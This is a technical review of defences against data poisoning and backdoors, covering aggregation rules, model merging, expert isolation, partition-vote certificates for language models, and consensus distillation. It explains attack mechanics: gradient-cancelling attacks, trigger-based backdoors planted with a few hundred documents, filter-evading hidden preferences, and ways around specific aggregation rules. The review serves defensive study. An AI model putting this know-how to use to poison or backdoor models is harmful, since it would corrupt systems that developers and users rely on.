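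Farhadkhani and colleagues study personalised learning, in which each user has a local model and all users share a global one. Training fits each local model to its user's data, with a penalty for moving away from the global model. The measure of each local model's error must be convex (shaped like a single valley). Any honest user who supplies enough data must also end up with the model they want. They proved that linear and logistic regression can meet the second condition.

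Suppose an attacker can steer the global model to some target by sending gradients that eventually settle down. The proof turns this into a data attack in two steps:

1. It finds a fixed local model that would produce the same final gradient.
2. It has the attacker label a large number of examples with that model. Because the system gives every user the model that fits their data, training recreates it.

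The resulting global model can be as close to the target as the attacker wants. The theorem does not cover gradient attacks that adapt at every step and never converge.

Known limits on gradient attacks therefore apply to poisoned data too. If F of N users are corrupt, no algorithm can guarantee that the distance between the global model and the average of the honest users' preferred models will be less than F/(N − F) times the largest disagreement among those preferred models. With 10% of users corrupt, that is one ninth of the largest disagreement. The limit holds even if every honest user supplies unlimited data.

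Farhadkhani and colleagues also tried the attack on MNIST. Ten honest users had 6,000 images each, and one attacker wanted the global model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attacker worked out the other users' combined gradient from the last change in the global model, then sent a gradient that would cancel it and move the model to the target. The attack succeeded when the penalty was the squared distance between local and global models. The attacker could then get almost the same result with 2,000 poisoned images, equal to 3.3% of the honest users' 60,000 images.

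The poisoned images lay close to the boundaries between digits, where each label has the most influence. Some of their pixel values were outside the valid range, so a simple check would have caught them. The attack also worked with only valid pixel values but needed many more images.

The gradient attack failed when the penalty was the plain distance instead of its square. A squared penalty lets a user pull harder the further away their local model is, whereas a plain distance caps every user's pull at the same level, much as the geometric median does. This failure doesn't show that the defence is safe, because Farhadkhani and colleagues note that their attack is probably not the best one against it.

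### When the plain average does better

Robust rules reduce the influence of gradients that are far from the rest. If honest sources differ a lot, this can remove more good data than bad. Peng and colleagues found that the plain average can then be the better choice, as long as the attacker can change only labels.

Wrong labels cannot make a gradient arbitrarily large. In softmax regression (logistic regression for more than two classes), the gradient of an example is at most twice as long as its feature vector, whatever its label. This limits A, the largest distance between a poisoned source's gradient and the honest average. The plain average leaves an error of order δ²A², compared with ρ²ξ² for a ρ-robust rule. When each honest source has examples of only one class, and no two share a class, ξ is about as large as A, and the plain average has the best possible order of error whatever share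 of sources is poisoned.

Peng and colleagues give an upper limit of order δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² on the trimmed mean's error in this case. With 10% of sources poisoned, that limit is about 1.6 times the figure for the plain average, and with 40% poisoned it is 25 times. This comparison ignores constants and a factor in their trimmed-mean bound that grows with the number of parameters or honest sources, whichever is smaller. A higher upper limit also doesn't prove that the trimmed mean does worse in practice.

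In their experiments, one of ten sources had poisoned labels, for example with each digit b relabelled as 9 − b. When they distributed the MNIST images among the sources at random, the plain average was clearly the least accurate rule for softmax regression. When the sources differed moderately, two of the robust methods did best. When each source had only one digit, the plain average beat all the robust rules, though it was still less accurate than training without an attack. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable in that case because the poisoned source had the only examples of its digit, and a robust rule that also ignores an unusual honest source loses a second digit.

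They also trained small neural networks while varying how much the sources differed and how many labels the attacker changed. When the sources differed most, the plain average was best at every attack strength, from no changed labels to all of them.

These results are consistent with Hoang's theorem, which depends on the attacker choosing the features. An attacker who can change only labels cannot align the poisoned gradients, and Hoang estimates that such attacks are weaker by a factor of about √D in high dimensions. A plain average over sources is therefore reasonable when the trainer collected the inputs, outsiders supplied only the labels, and the sources differ greatly. If outsiders also supply the inputs, a single source can send features large enough to dominate the average, so the trainer needs a robust rule or at least a limit on the length of each gradient.

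## Neural networks: which guarantees carry over and which do not

The certificate for partition voting carries over unchanged to any neural network whose training is deterministic, although splitting the data lowers accuracy. The theory of source-based learning does not carry over. Hoang proved that attackers can choose the parameters of large linear and logistic regressions, but the proof relies on properties that neural networks lack. Only rough estimates exist for networks.

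### Rough thresholds for neural networks

In linear regression, an honest example's gradient always lies along its feature vector. A neural network's gradient can vary in more directions. For a network with D parameters and d_y outputs, trained on squared error, each example's gradient is a sum of d_y vectors, each multiplied by the error in one output. Each vector is the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters. Changing the label changes only the errors, so the example's gradient stays within the span of these vectors, which has at most d_y dimensions. In a classifier with |Y| classes, each input has only |Y| possible gradients, one per label, and they span at most |Y| dimensions.

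If those dimensions are random, the estimate for sources that supply several examples applies here too: at most about √(d/D) of each honest pull is useful, where d is the number of dimensions. P poisoned examples can therefore match the combined pull of H honest ones once D reaches about

- d_y H²/P² for regression, or
- |Y| H²/P² for classification.

These formulas leave out constants and logarithms. With 100 honest examples for each poisoned one, they give a threshold of 100,000 parameters for ten classes and 10 million for 1,000 classes. A language model that picks each token from a list of 100,000 is a classifier with 100,000 classes, so its threshold would be a billion parameters. Hoang concludes that models in highly adversarial settings, such as language processing, should not grow beyond billions of parameters, even as their training data grows.

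Hoang's proven bound on the useful share of a gradient is much looser, at 1,150√(d ln(1 + d)/D). Using it would raise the ten-class threshold from 100,000 parameters to about 320 billion. But the constant and the logarithm seem unnecessary. The projection of a unit vector onto a random d-dimensional subspace has an average squared length of d/D. The inner product of the original vector with any unit vector in that subspace is at most the projection's length, so the average useful share is at most √(d/D).

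Hoang names two gaps that are more serious. One is that an attacker may be unable to find an example with the gradient the attack needs. Suppose a tiny network predicts v × max(0, ux), where the parameters u and v both equal 1. If the error on an example is e, the gradient for each parameter is ex when x is positive and zero when x is negative. The two gradients are always equal, so no set of examples can push u up and v down at the same time. Larger networks give an attacker far more options. Researchers studying privacy in federated learning have often reconstructed an input from a gradient, but success isn't guaranteed.

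The other gap is that the linear theorem assumes honest gradients are equally likely to point in any direction, whereas a network's architecture and training data make some directions more likely than others. Hoang expects this to push the real thresholds above the estimates.

A neural network's error surface has many minima, so training may also settle somewhere other than the attacker's target. But an attacker who wants a backdoor does not need one exact set of parameters, since many sets produce the same behaviour. The estimates could be wrong in either direction, so a trainer should not use them to pick a safe model size.

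In linear models, the penalty on large parameters puts distant targets out of reach, but it gives only limited help for neural networks. Suppose the trainer clips gradients to length 1 and uses a penalty strength of 0.01, which limits the parameter vector to a length of 100. A network with a million parameters of typical size 0.02 has a parameter vector of length 20, so a backdoored version of about the same length would be well within the limit. The penalty also breaks the symmetry on which the proof depends, so Hoang has only an informal argument about which targets remain reachable.

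### Why averaging weights is not a vote

Running an ensemble on every query takes a lot of compute, so a trainer may want to merge the base models into one by averaging their weights. For linear models, this gives the same predictions as averaging the outputs, but for neural networks it does not.

The tiny network above predicts 4x for positive inputs if u = 1 and v = 4. It makes the same predictions on every input if u = 4 and v = 1. Averaging these two sets of weights gives u = v = 2.5, and the merged network predicts 6.25x for positive inputs instead of 4x.

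An attacker can corrupt a network merged by averaging weights even if every submitted network predicts correctly. Suppose each network computes uvx for positive inputs x, and two honest networks have u = v = 1, so they predict x. The attacker submits a third with u = 100 and v = 0.01, which also predicts x, so testing its predictions on these inputs can't detect the attack. The merged network has u = 34 and v = 0.67 and predicts about 22.8x, while the median of the three separate predictions is still x. The merged network's error is therefore unbounded even when only one of the three models is corrupt, and merging has no certificate comparable to the one for voting.

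People usually merge networks that started from the same pretrained model. Their weights stay fairly close together, so the merged network's outputs are more like an average of the individual networks' outputs. One extreme model can still shift an average a long way, especially if the attacker submits the weights directly instead of poisoning the training data.

### Merging as a defence against backdoors

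Merging models often weakens backdoors, though without any guarantee. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) trained BERT, a small language model, to judge the sentiment of film reviews. They made five backdoored versions, each by poisoning 20% of the training data with a different kind of trigger, such as rare words or an inserted sentence. Then they averaged the weights of these five models and one clean model.

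The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label. Merging the models cut this rate from an average of 95.0% to 23.1%. A clean model scored 18.4%, since altering a review sometimes causes a mistake without any backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93%. But each backdoor was in only one of the six models, so this experiment does not show what would happen if an attacker planted the same backdoor in several.

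The rare-word backdoor became much less effective as Arora and colleagues merged the backdoored model with more clean models, each trained on a different collection of reviews. The attack succeeded 99.5% of the time after merging with a model trained on IMDB reviews, 45.8% after adding a second trained on Amazon reviews, and 13.1% after adding a third trained on Yelp reviews. Training time also mattered. When the backdoored model had trained for nine passes through its data and the clean one for only three, attack success after merging was 67.3%. Arora and colleagues describe their evidence as empirical and call for a theory of how many models are needed to counter a given attack.

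Merging a few models also gave weak protection in later tests. In *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025), averaging two models with different backdoors left attack success rates between 33.7% and 64.3%, depending on the pair, compared with 22.1% for a clean model. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) tested an attack designed with merging in mind. It succeeded more than 87% of the time when the merge included two or three models, but never when it included seven, where each model's changes count for only a seventh of the result. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the attack might survive this dilution.

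Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Backdoor Vectors*, they describe merging as highly susceptible to a backdoor in a single contributed model. They studied image models, including merges of one backdoored model with nine clean ones. The strongest earlier attacks used triggers that already mislead the public model that all contributors start from. The clean models probably inherit some of this weakness, which would explain why adding more of them does not reliably dilute the attack.

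Pawlak and colleagues propose that the trainer plant a simple backdoor, such as one triggered by a white square, in a private copy of the model, measure how this changes the weights, and subtract that change from the merged model. They report that this also weakens backdoors the trainer does not know about. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) instead optimises masks during merging to reduce the influence of backdoors while preserving performance.

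These defences may be worth using when a trainer has to merge the models. A trainer who can run the models separately gets a guarantee by taking a vote over their predictions.

### How shared components break isolation

Separate voting models are isolated only if they share nothing an attacker could have influenced. Sharing is tempting because it can recover most of the accuracy lost to partitioning. When Levine and Feizi had 100 traffic-sign models share image descriptions learned from the pooled images, the ensemble's accuracy rose from 55.90% to 96.76%.

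The network that produces such descriptions is often called a backbone. Suppose an attacker's images make it describe any photograph with a certain sticker as it would describe a stork. Every base model that can recognise storks will then tend to vote "stork" for a photograph of a heron with the sticker, even if its own partition is clean, so one poisoned source can change all 100 votes. The trainer can still compute a certificate from the vote counts, say 40, but it will not apply to this attack.

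The certificate's coverage depends on where the backbone came from. If the backbone was fully trained before the current sources supplied any data, those sources cannot change it, and the certificate covers the base models' training data but not the backbone's. A popular backbone trained on the public web may contain a backdoor that affects every base model's vote. If the current sources also supplied data for the backbone, the certificate covers only changes that leave the backbone the same, such as changes to labels when the backbone was trained without them.

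Hyperparameters, the settings the trainer chooses before training, can cause the same problem. Suppose the trainer tries five learning rates on the pooled data and uses the best one for every partition. If the results are close, a few poisoned examples might change which rate is chosen, and all the base models would then train differently. Choosing a backbone by comparing several on the pooled data has the same flaw.

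The trainer can avoid this by fixing the settings in advance, tuning them on trusted data, or tuning them separately within each partition. With more compute, the trainer can keep the pooled tuning by training a full ensemble for each of the five learning rates and calculating all five certificates for an input. If all five ensembles give the same answer, the smallest certificate holds whichever rate the attacker causes the trainer to choose.

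### Separate experts joined by a router

Some designs keep data apart inside a single network. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model for organisations that want to contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. It uses a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several small networks called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token.

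The system works as follows:

1. The developers train a public model on public data and give every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner copies the public expert in each layer and trains the copy on its own data. The public expert and the rest of the network stay frozen, so the new expert learns to work alongside them.
3. Each owner also trains a list of numbers that describes its kind of text. The router compares each token with these lists to score the experts.
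4. The developers collect the experts and lists into one model. For each token, the router picks the highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to higher scores.

The developers can also tune the router afterwards on public text that resembles the private data. The largest mixture in the main experiments had 37 billion parameters in total. It contained one public expert and seven others, and used four experts at a time.

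Shi and colleagues compared this design with other ways of using the same kinds of data (public text, mathematics, code and educational text). The table gives average scores over 24 tasks.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| Separate models with averaged weights | 39.6 |
| Separate models with a weighted average of their outputs | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts trained on pooled data, same computation | 46.3 |
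| Ordinary mixture of experts trained on pooled data, twice the computation | 51.5 |

Keeping the data apart reduced accuracy much less here than it does in partition voting. One reason is that the experts all start from a public model trained on a trillion tokens, so they do not have to learn language from their own data. Another is that they learn to work alongside the frozen public expert. With neither that step nor the final tuning of the router, the score was only 38.8.

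The main experiments test control over data rather than resistance to poisoning. Removing the expert trained on news made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on other tasks. Shi and colleagues also tried to extract training data by giving the model the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents. It reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for a public model that had never trained on them.

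The design confines each owner's data to its own expert and list, so removing both removes the data's influence, unless the developers have since tuned the router with them in place. While a poisoned expert is in use, however, the other experts cannot outvote it. If four experts have equal weight and three output 2 while the poisoned one outputs −100, the combined output is −23.5. A dishonest owner could also train its list of numbers so that the router sends its expert text that the expert should not handle. Because every expert builds on the public model, a backdoor in the public data could affect the whole system and would remain after any expert was removed.

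Strict separation seems harder to keep when developers turn a raw language model into an assistant. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that freezing the shared layers works for the first stage of training but not for this later one. In one test, an expert had to learn special tokens for using software tools. It scored 20.3 on tool use when the layers that convert tokens to and from numbers were frozen, and 46.4 when they could change.

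The paper's solution is to let each expert's training change the shared layers and then average those layers across experts. This weakens the isolation, because a poisoned source can affect the model's output on any input through the averaged layers, even when the router does not choose the expert trained on that source. To remove a source, the developers would have to delete its expert and recalculate the average without it.

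### Restricting which parameters the data can change

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) isolates data without building separate experts. The network predicts with all its parameters, as usual. During training, a mask blocks part of each example's gradient, so the example updates only the region the trainer has chosen. After training, the trainer can delete a region to remove what the network learned there.

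They tested this on a language model with 28 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They wanted to remove its ability to predict stories that mentioned forests or trees, which made up 20% of the data. They added extra neurons, routed selected words in those stories to them, and deleted the neurons after training. Training briefly on the other stories then repaired some of the damage.

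When only some of the forest stories had labels, this method removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than retraining from scratch without the labelled ones, but it also made the model worse at predicting other stories. When every forest story had a label, the ability was hardest to restore by further training if the model had been retrained without those stories.

They also tried a 700-million-parameter model, routing 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to a small region. They deleted the region, then retrained the model briefly on ordinary text and then on two virology-related examples. Its prediction loss was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion on biology texts, compared with 0.032 on ordinary web text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the measurement hardly changed the result, so the region had learned more than those words.

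Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once a region has learned something useful from the routed data, it also helps predict similar data that the trainer did not route, so the rest of the network gets a weaker training signal to learn the same thing. This could help against poisoning if a trainer found some of the poisoned documents and the region absorbed the effect of the others. However, the main experiments test removing capabilities and steering behaviour, so they do not show whether this works for a backdoor. The results also depend heavily on which data and which region the trainer chooses.

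Absorption is also why gradient routing does not create a true sandbox. Suppose a model predicts a + b for every input. Honest data, whose correct answer is 2, can change only a, while an attacker's data can change only b. If the attacker's data push b up to 10, the honest data push a down to −8 to keep the total at 2. Deleting b then leaves a prediction of −8. The attacker's data therefore determined the final value of a, even though they never updated it directly.

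## Applying partitions to language models

A language model generates text one token at a time, choosing each token based on the text so far. Base models trained on separate partitions can vote on each token, just as they would on the label of a photograph, but the certificate for a single vote does not cover the whole answer.

### Stability and validity

One difficulty is that the vote on each token depends on the tokens already chosen. Suppose 20 base models vote on the sixth token of an answer and the winner has a large lead. The certificate for that vote applies only if the first five tokens stay the same. If an attacker changes the third token, the models' input for the sixth vote is different, and the certificate no longer applies.

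Another difficulty is that many changes to a model's output are harmless. "You should wipe the counter" and "To clean the counter, wipe it" differ from the first token onwards, but both are fine answers. Changing a single digit in a chemical recipe, however, could be dangerous. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that the usual terms for attacks on classifiers do not cover this variety. Someone attacking a classifier wants either one particular wrong label or any wrong label, whereas someone attacking a language model may want a particular word or a general quality, such as being insulting, that many different sentences could have.

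In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker therefore define two separate guarantees against an attacker who can make up to k changes to the training data:

- Stability means that the attacker cannot change any of the first L tokens of the answer.
- Validity means that the attacker cannot make the model produce a specified harmful output.

Stability suits outputs such as a dosage or a bank transfer, where every character matters, while validity suits ordinary conversation. Validity covers only the outputs on the trainer's list, so a certificate that rules out "mix bleach with ammonia" does not rule out "combine ammonia and bleach".

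### Ruling out a harmful token

For the stability of a single token, the ordinary vote certificate is enough. For validity, Ghitu and Wicker introduce Targeted Partition Aggregation, which calculates how many base models an attacker would have to corrupt to make one chosen token win:

1. Train one base model on each partition and count their votes for the next token.
2. Choose the harmful token to rule out, called the target.
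3. Take one vote from whichever other token currently has the most, and give it to the target.
4. Repeat until the target has more votes than every other token. The number of votes moved is the number of base models the attacker must corrupt.

This is the attacker's most efficient strategy, because each corrupted model adds one vote to the target and also weakens the target's strongest rival. As in the ordinary certificate, the calculation assumes that one bad training example can corrupt a base model.

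Suppose 20 models give four tokens 10, 6, 3 and 1 votes, and a tie goes to whichever token was ahead before the attack. An attacker who only wants to change the winner can switch three models from the leader to the runner-up, which then wins 9–7. Switching two would only tie them at 8–8.

An attacker can change this token with three corrupted models but needs six to force the harmful token, which starts with one vote. Moving four votes from the leader to the harmful token makes the counts 6, 6, 3 and 5. Moving a fifth makes them 5, 6, 3 and 6, and the harmful token loses the tie. Moving a sixth, this time from the original runner-up, makes them 5, 5, 3 and 7, and the harmful token wins.

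The two numbers are the same when the models are unanimous. If all 20 vote for one token, any other token needs 11 votes to win.

The paper's formula for the validity number appears to include the target's existing votes. If two tokens have 10 and 8 votes, moving two votes from the first to the second makes the second win, but the formula gives at least 8. Counting the moves directly, as above, avoids this problem. If the experiments used the formula as printed, their validity figures are too high wherever some models already voted for the harmful token.

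### From one token to a conversation

To certify several tokens, the ensemble votes on them in order. After each vote, every base model adds the winning token to its text before voting on the next one. If the certificates for the first three tokens are 8, 5 and 6, an attacker who makes up to five changes cannot alter any of the three tokens. The first token stays the same, so the second vote starts from the same text, and the same is true of the third. The certificate for the stability of the whole passage is the smallest of the individual certificates.

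Ghitu and Wicker also use the smallest value for validity, which is more cautious than necessary for an exact phrase. Suppose forcing the three tokens of a harmful phrase takes 2, 9 and 4 corrupted models respectively. The attacker has to win all three votes, so forcing the whole phrase takes at least 9 corrupted models, even though the smallest value is 2.

Voting token by token is slow because every model has to wait for all the others at each token. In the phrase-level version, each model writes several tokens on its own, and the ensemble votes on the complete phrases. For a harmful text of a given length, checking five tokens at a time takes about a fifth of the computation of checking them one by one. But longer phrases split the vote more. Twenty models that all refuse a request may word the refusal in 20 different ways, so no phrase wins by a useful margin.

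When Ghitu and Wicker tried five-token phrases, some later phrases in an answer had larger certificates than the first ones. The models had converged on stock refusals such as "I can't help you with that", especially when each had little training data. A large certificate can therefore result merely from the models all giving the same generic reply.

The multi-turn version assumes that an attack must succeed in more than one reply, so it does not protect a user who acts on the first answer. If a user receives dangerous cleaning advice and asks "Are you sure?", the attacker has to keep the harmful answer in the second reply. The base models that are easiest to corrupt may differ between turns, so changing both answers can take more poisoned data than changing either one. The trainer calculates the amount needed with the same kind of optimisation used for a collective certificate on a set of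 photographs.

The published calculation is also inconsistent with the accompanying theorem. The calculation maximises the share of prompts that an attacker can change, but the theorem uses the result as the share that stays safe. The multi-turn figures below therefore need checking.

### What the certificates cover in practice

In the largest test, the model had to call the right software tool for a user's request. Ghitu and Wicker took 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools from the Toucan dataset and divided them into 500 partitions of 100. They fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters, on each partition. To save computation, they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

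For the median test request, the ensemble's certificate against calling any other valid tool was 249 changes, or 0.5% of the training data. The maximum with 500 partitions is about 250, so the models were almost unanimous. Since rewriting an example counts as two changes, the certificate covers about 124 rewritten examples.

The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model without fine-tuning. A certificate only guarantees that poison will not change the ensemble's call, so it can protect a wrong call. The comparison does not include a single model trained on all 50,000 examples, so it does not show how much partitioning reduced accuracy.

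Training all 500 models took under two hours on one graphics processor, but answering a request took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, because the processor ran the models one after another. Running them in parallel would bring the time back down but would require far more hardware. Ghitu and Wicker also tried training only the last three of the model's 16 layers. The other 13 are then identical in every copy and need to run only once per token, which made answers up to 5.9 times faster. But accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163 changes.

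Another experiment tested preference training, which teaches a model using pairs of responses marked with the one people prefer. It split Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless responses into 20 partitions and used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on such pairs. The table shows the average number of tokens at the start of an answer that were certified as stable, with ordinary voting and with a run-off between the two leading tokens.

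| Model | Vote | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Ordinary | 6.14 | 1.44 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-1B | Run-off | 8.09 | 3.65 | 0.80 |
| Gemma2-2B | Ordinary | 5.75 | 1.26 | 0.25 |
| Gemma2-2B | Run-off | 8.31 | 3.18 | 0.78 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Ordinary | 6.30 | 2.08 | 0.45 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Run-off | 7.96 | 4.52 | 1.30 |

The paper's headline figure of eight stable tokens, about half a sentence, is for run-off voting with a single changed example. With nine changed examples, the guarantee usually covers one token or none.

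Ghitu and Wicker could certify validity for more tokens. For each prompt, they used the dataset's less safe response as the harmful text to rule out. They certified an average of 20 to 25 tokens against one change and eight or nine against nine changes. Against nine changes, they could rule out the harmful first token for only 26% to 55% of prompts when considering each prompt separately. With the multi-turn calculation on batches of 100 prompts, the share was 93% to 99%, but the attack could still succeed on a few of the prompts.

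Ghitu and Wicker conclude that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, is much more stable than DPO, but their experiments do not isolate the effect of the training method. The supervised test used 500 partitions and had models choose among 150 tools, whereas the DPO tests used 20 partitions and open-ended conversation, with different models and data. However they were trained, models would probably agree more often on the name of a tool than on the wording of an open-ended reply. A fair test would use both methods on the same task.

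They also attacked the preference-trained ensembles directly. They poisoned 10% of the data so that the models would mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?". They measured the attack's success rate by how much more often a model mentioned the subject after this trigger than a cleanly trained model did. In the worst case for each model, the rate fell from 48.9% with a single model to 5.7% with the ensemble for OLMo-1B, and from 40.5% to 2.9% for Qwen1.5-4B. The ensemble did better in all 24 comparisons.

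No certificate covers an attack this large, because poison spread through 10% of the data reaches every partition. Each base model probably had about the same share of poisoned examples as the single model. But the single model trained for 5,000 steps and each base model for only 250, so the ensemble may have resisted the backdoor mainly because its base models learned less from their data. Training a single model for 250 steps would have helped to separate the effect of partitioning from that of shorter training.

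### Where 250 poisoned documents would go

These certificates apply only to data added after pretraining, because every base model started as a copy of the same pretrained model. An attacker who posts documents on the public web is more likely to reach the pretraining data than a company's fine-tuning set.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in pretraining at every model size they tested, and they found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples in which the model complied after a trigger. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the full safety training of a commercial model.

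If the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant, partitioning could make the attack much harder, because the attacker may need that number in each of many partitions. If a trainer hashes each document separately into one of 100 partitions, 250 poisoned documents would reach about 92 partitions, with two or three documents in most of them. The table compares this method with hashing by source. It assumes that a base model needs about 250 poisoned documents to learn the backdoor, that the clean models agree on the right answer, and that the attacker needs 51 votes.

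| Poison | Partitions formed by document | Partitions formed by source |
|---|---|---|
| 250 documents from one source | Reaches about 92 partitions, so no certificate covers it, but the backdoor probably fails | Reaches one partition, so the certificate covers it; one model probably learns the backdoor and the others outvote it |
| 250 documents from 250 sources | Same as above | Reaches about 92 partitions, so no certificate covers it, but the backdoor probably fails |
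| 12,750 documents from one source, reworded to put 250 in each of 51 partitions | Backdoor probably succeeds | Reaches one partition, so the certificate covers it |
| 12,750 documents from 51 sources, with 250 in each of 51 partitions | Backdoor probably succeeds | Backdoor probably succeeds |

Whether the trainer hashes documents or sources, this particular attack would need about 51 times as many documents as it does against a single model. One prolific source can carry it out alone if the trainer hashes documents, but hashing sources means the attacker has to control 51 of them.

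The probable failures in the table are not guarantees, because a different attack might corrupt a base model with only two or three documents.

Partitioning the pretraining data would also greatly reduce quality. The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient use of computing power. With 100 partitions, each base model would have 2.6 billion tokens, enough by the same rule for only 130 million parameters. An ensemble of these models would write far worse text than the 13-billion-parameter model. The base models would also be smaller than any model in the pretraining experiments, so the number of documents needed to poison each one is unknown. Designs such as FlexOlmo avoid this loss of quality by giving up isolation in the public model that all the experts share.

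### Poison that filters cannot find

A trainer who cannot partition the pretraining data can try to filter out the poison instead. Filters can work well against crude attacks, such as documents full of gibberish, but some poisoned text looks ordinary. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that such text can change a model's preferences even after the trainer has filtered and rewritten it.

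Researchers instructed a language model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer general questions briefly. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns associated with the target, or in which another model detected a favourable attitude to it. The remaining data included answers such as "A software intermediary" to a question about what an API is. Other models fine-tuned on this data began to name the target as their favourite. This happened even when the model that wrote the answers and the model that learned from them came from different companies.

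Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. A filter model given the target and an exact description of the attack flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, although similar filters caught every poisoned example in several older attacks. Having another model paraphrase every answer helped more. With Ronald Reagan as the target, GPT-4.1 mini named him in 24% of answers after paraphrasing, compared with 78% when the only defence was deleting a random tenth of the data. A classifier trained on examples of the poison stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

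These conditions were hard for the defenders because the main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers. The attack's strength depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, unlike that of the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied. For example, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 out of 10,000.

The way the trainer forms partitions affects how many models a poisoned source can reach. Suppose one vendor supplies 40% of a fine-tuning set and all of its examples carry a hidden preference. If the trainer assigns each example to a partition by hashing it individually, every partition will be about 40% poisoned, and every base model may pick up the preference. If the trainer gives each vendor its own partition, only one base model is exposed. Hashing examples individually might dilute a backdoor that needs a fixed number of examples, but not an attack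 that depends on the percentage of poisoned examples.

### Turning isolated teachers into one model

A trainer who has isolated the sources may still be unable to run a whole ensemble for every user. One solution is distillation, in which a single new model (the student) learns from the combined answers of the separate models (the teachers).

*Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016) introduced the precedent, PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), to protect private records. As *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) describes it, the trainer divides the private data among teacher models, has them vote on labels for public, unlabelled inputs, and trains a student model on those labels. The student is never given the private data, and people can use the student without access to the teachers.

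PATE's guarantees concern privacy, but the vote certificates can also protect a student against poisoning. Suppose the public inputs are clean, the student's training is deterministic, and the teachers vote without the random noise that PATE adds for privacy. If every label has a certificate of at least 5, an attacker who corrupts five partitions cannot change any label, so the trained student is identical. The student's certificate is therefore the smallest certificate among its training labels.

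With thousands of labels, at least one vote will probably be close, which makes the smallest certificate zero. The trainer can discard inputs with close votes, but an attacker may then be able to influence which inputs stay. The problem is worse for generated text, where every token of every answer is a separate vote. According to the 2016 paper, PATE also needs many teachers with separate data, and probably more for tasks with many possible answers. Each token in a language model's output has tens of thousands of possible values.

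*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models, but without a certificate. The method fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each source's data, producing one teacher per source. The teachers then jointly write new answers to all the training prompts, and a fresh copy of the base model trains on those answers. The hope is that sources hired to teach the same skill will agree on that skill but have different flaws.

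Their simplest way of combining teachers takes the lowest probability that any teacher gives each token, then rescales these values to add up to 1. Suppose an honest teacher gives "The" a probability of 99% and "Eagle" 1%, while a poisoned teacher gives "The" 10% and "Eagle" 90%. Averaging would give "Eagle" 45.5%. The lowest values are 10% for "The" and 1% for "Eagle", so after rescaling "Eagle" gets about 9%.

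An attacker who knows this rule can get around it by suppressing the alternatives to "Eagle". If the poisoned teacher gives "The" only 0.01% and "Eagle" the rest, the lowest values are 0.01% for "The" and the honest teacher's 1% for "Eagle". After rescaling, "Eagle" rises to 99%.

Their other main rule compares each teacher with the base model. If all the teachers raise a token's probability, the rule uses the smallest increase, and if they all lower it, the smallest decrease. Otherwise it keeps the base model's probability. In this example, if the honest teacher has left the base model's values unchanged, "Eagle" stays at 1% however extreme the poisoned teacher is. More generally, each token's score before rescaling lies between the base model's value and any honest teacher's value. This limit makes the rule seem safer, although an attacker can still block useful learning and small changes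 might add up over a long answer.

Narang and colleagues tested this rule on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that never mention it. Two sources taught a student model to end its answers with a joke. Each also included number sequences written by a model with a hidden preference, for pandas in one source and eagles in the other. The student included the joke in 86% of its answers, but its preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points above the base model's.

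In a more practical test, four teachers learned to identify what users were asking for, and up to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. The students identified requests correctly 86% to 88% of the time, compared with 66% for the base model, and gave bad medical advice in 2.5% to 5% of answers. One clean teacher was enough to block the bad advice because the rule requires all the teachers to agree.

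Requiring unanimity also lets any single source block something useful. When three of four sources taught the joke, the unanimous rule produced no jokes in 128 answers, while requiring only three teachers to agree restored the joke in 104. But in the medical test, requiring only three to agree allowed bad advice in 36 of 80 answers when three teachers had learned it. If f of m sources may be corrupt, the number required to agree must be more than f, to keep out their shared flaws, and no more than m − f, to stop them from blocking useful skills. Both conditions can hold only if fewer than half the sources are corrupt.

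Distillation kept most of the benefit. In a simpler test with visible flaws, the student added the joke to 301 of 320 answers, compared with 305 when the teachers wrote the answers together. Neither the student's answers nor the teachers' joint answers showed the flaws. Running the student takes one model evaluation per token instead of several.

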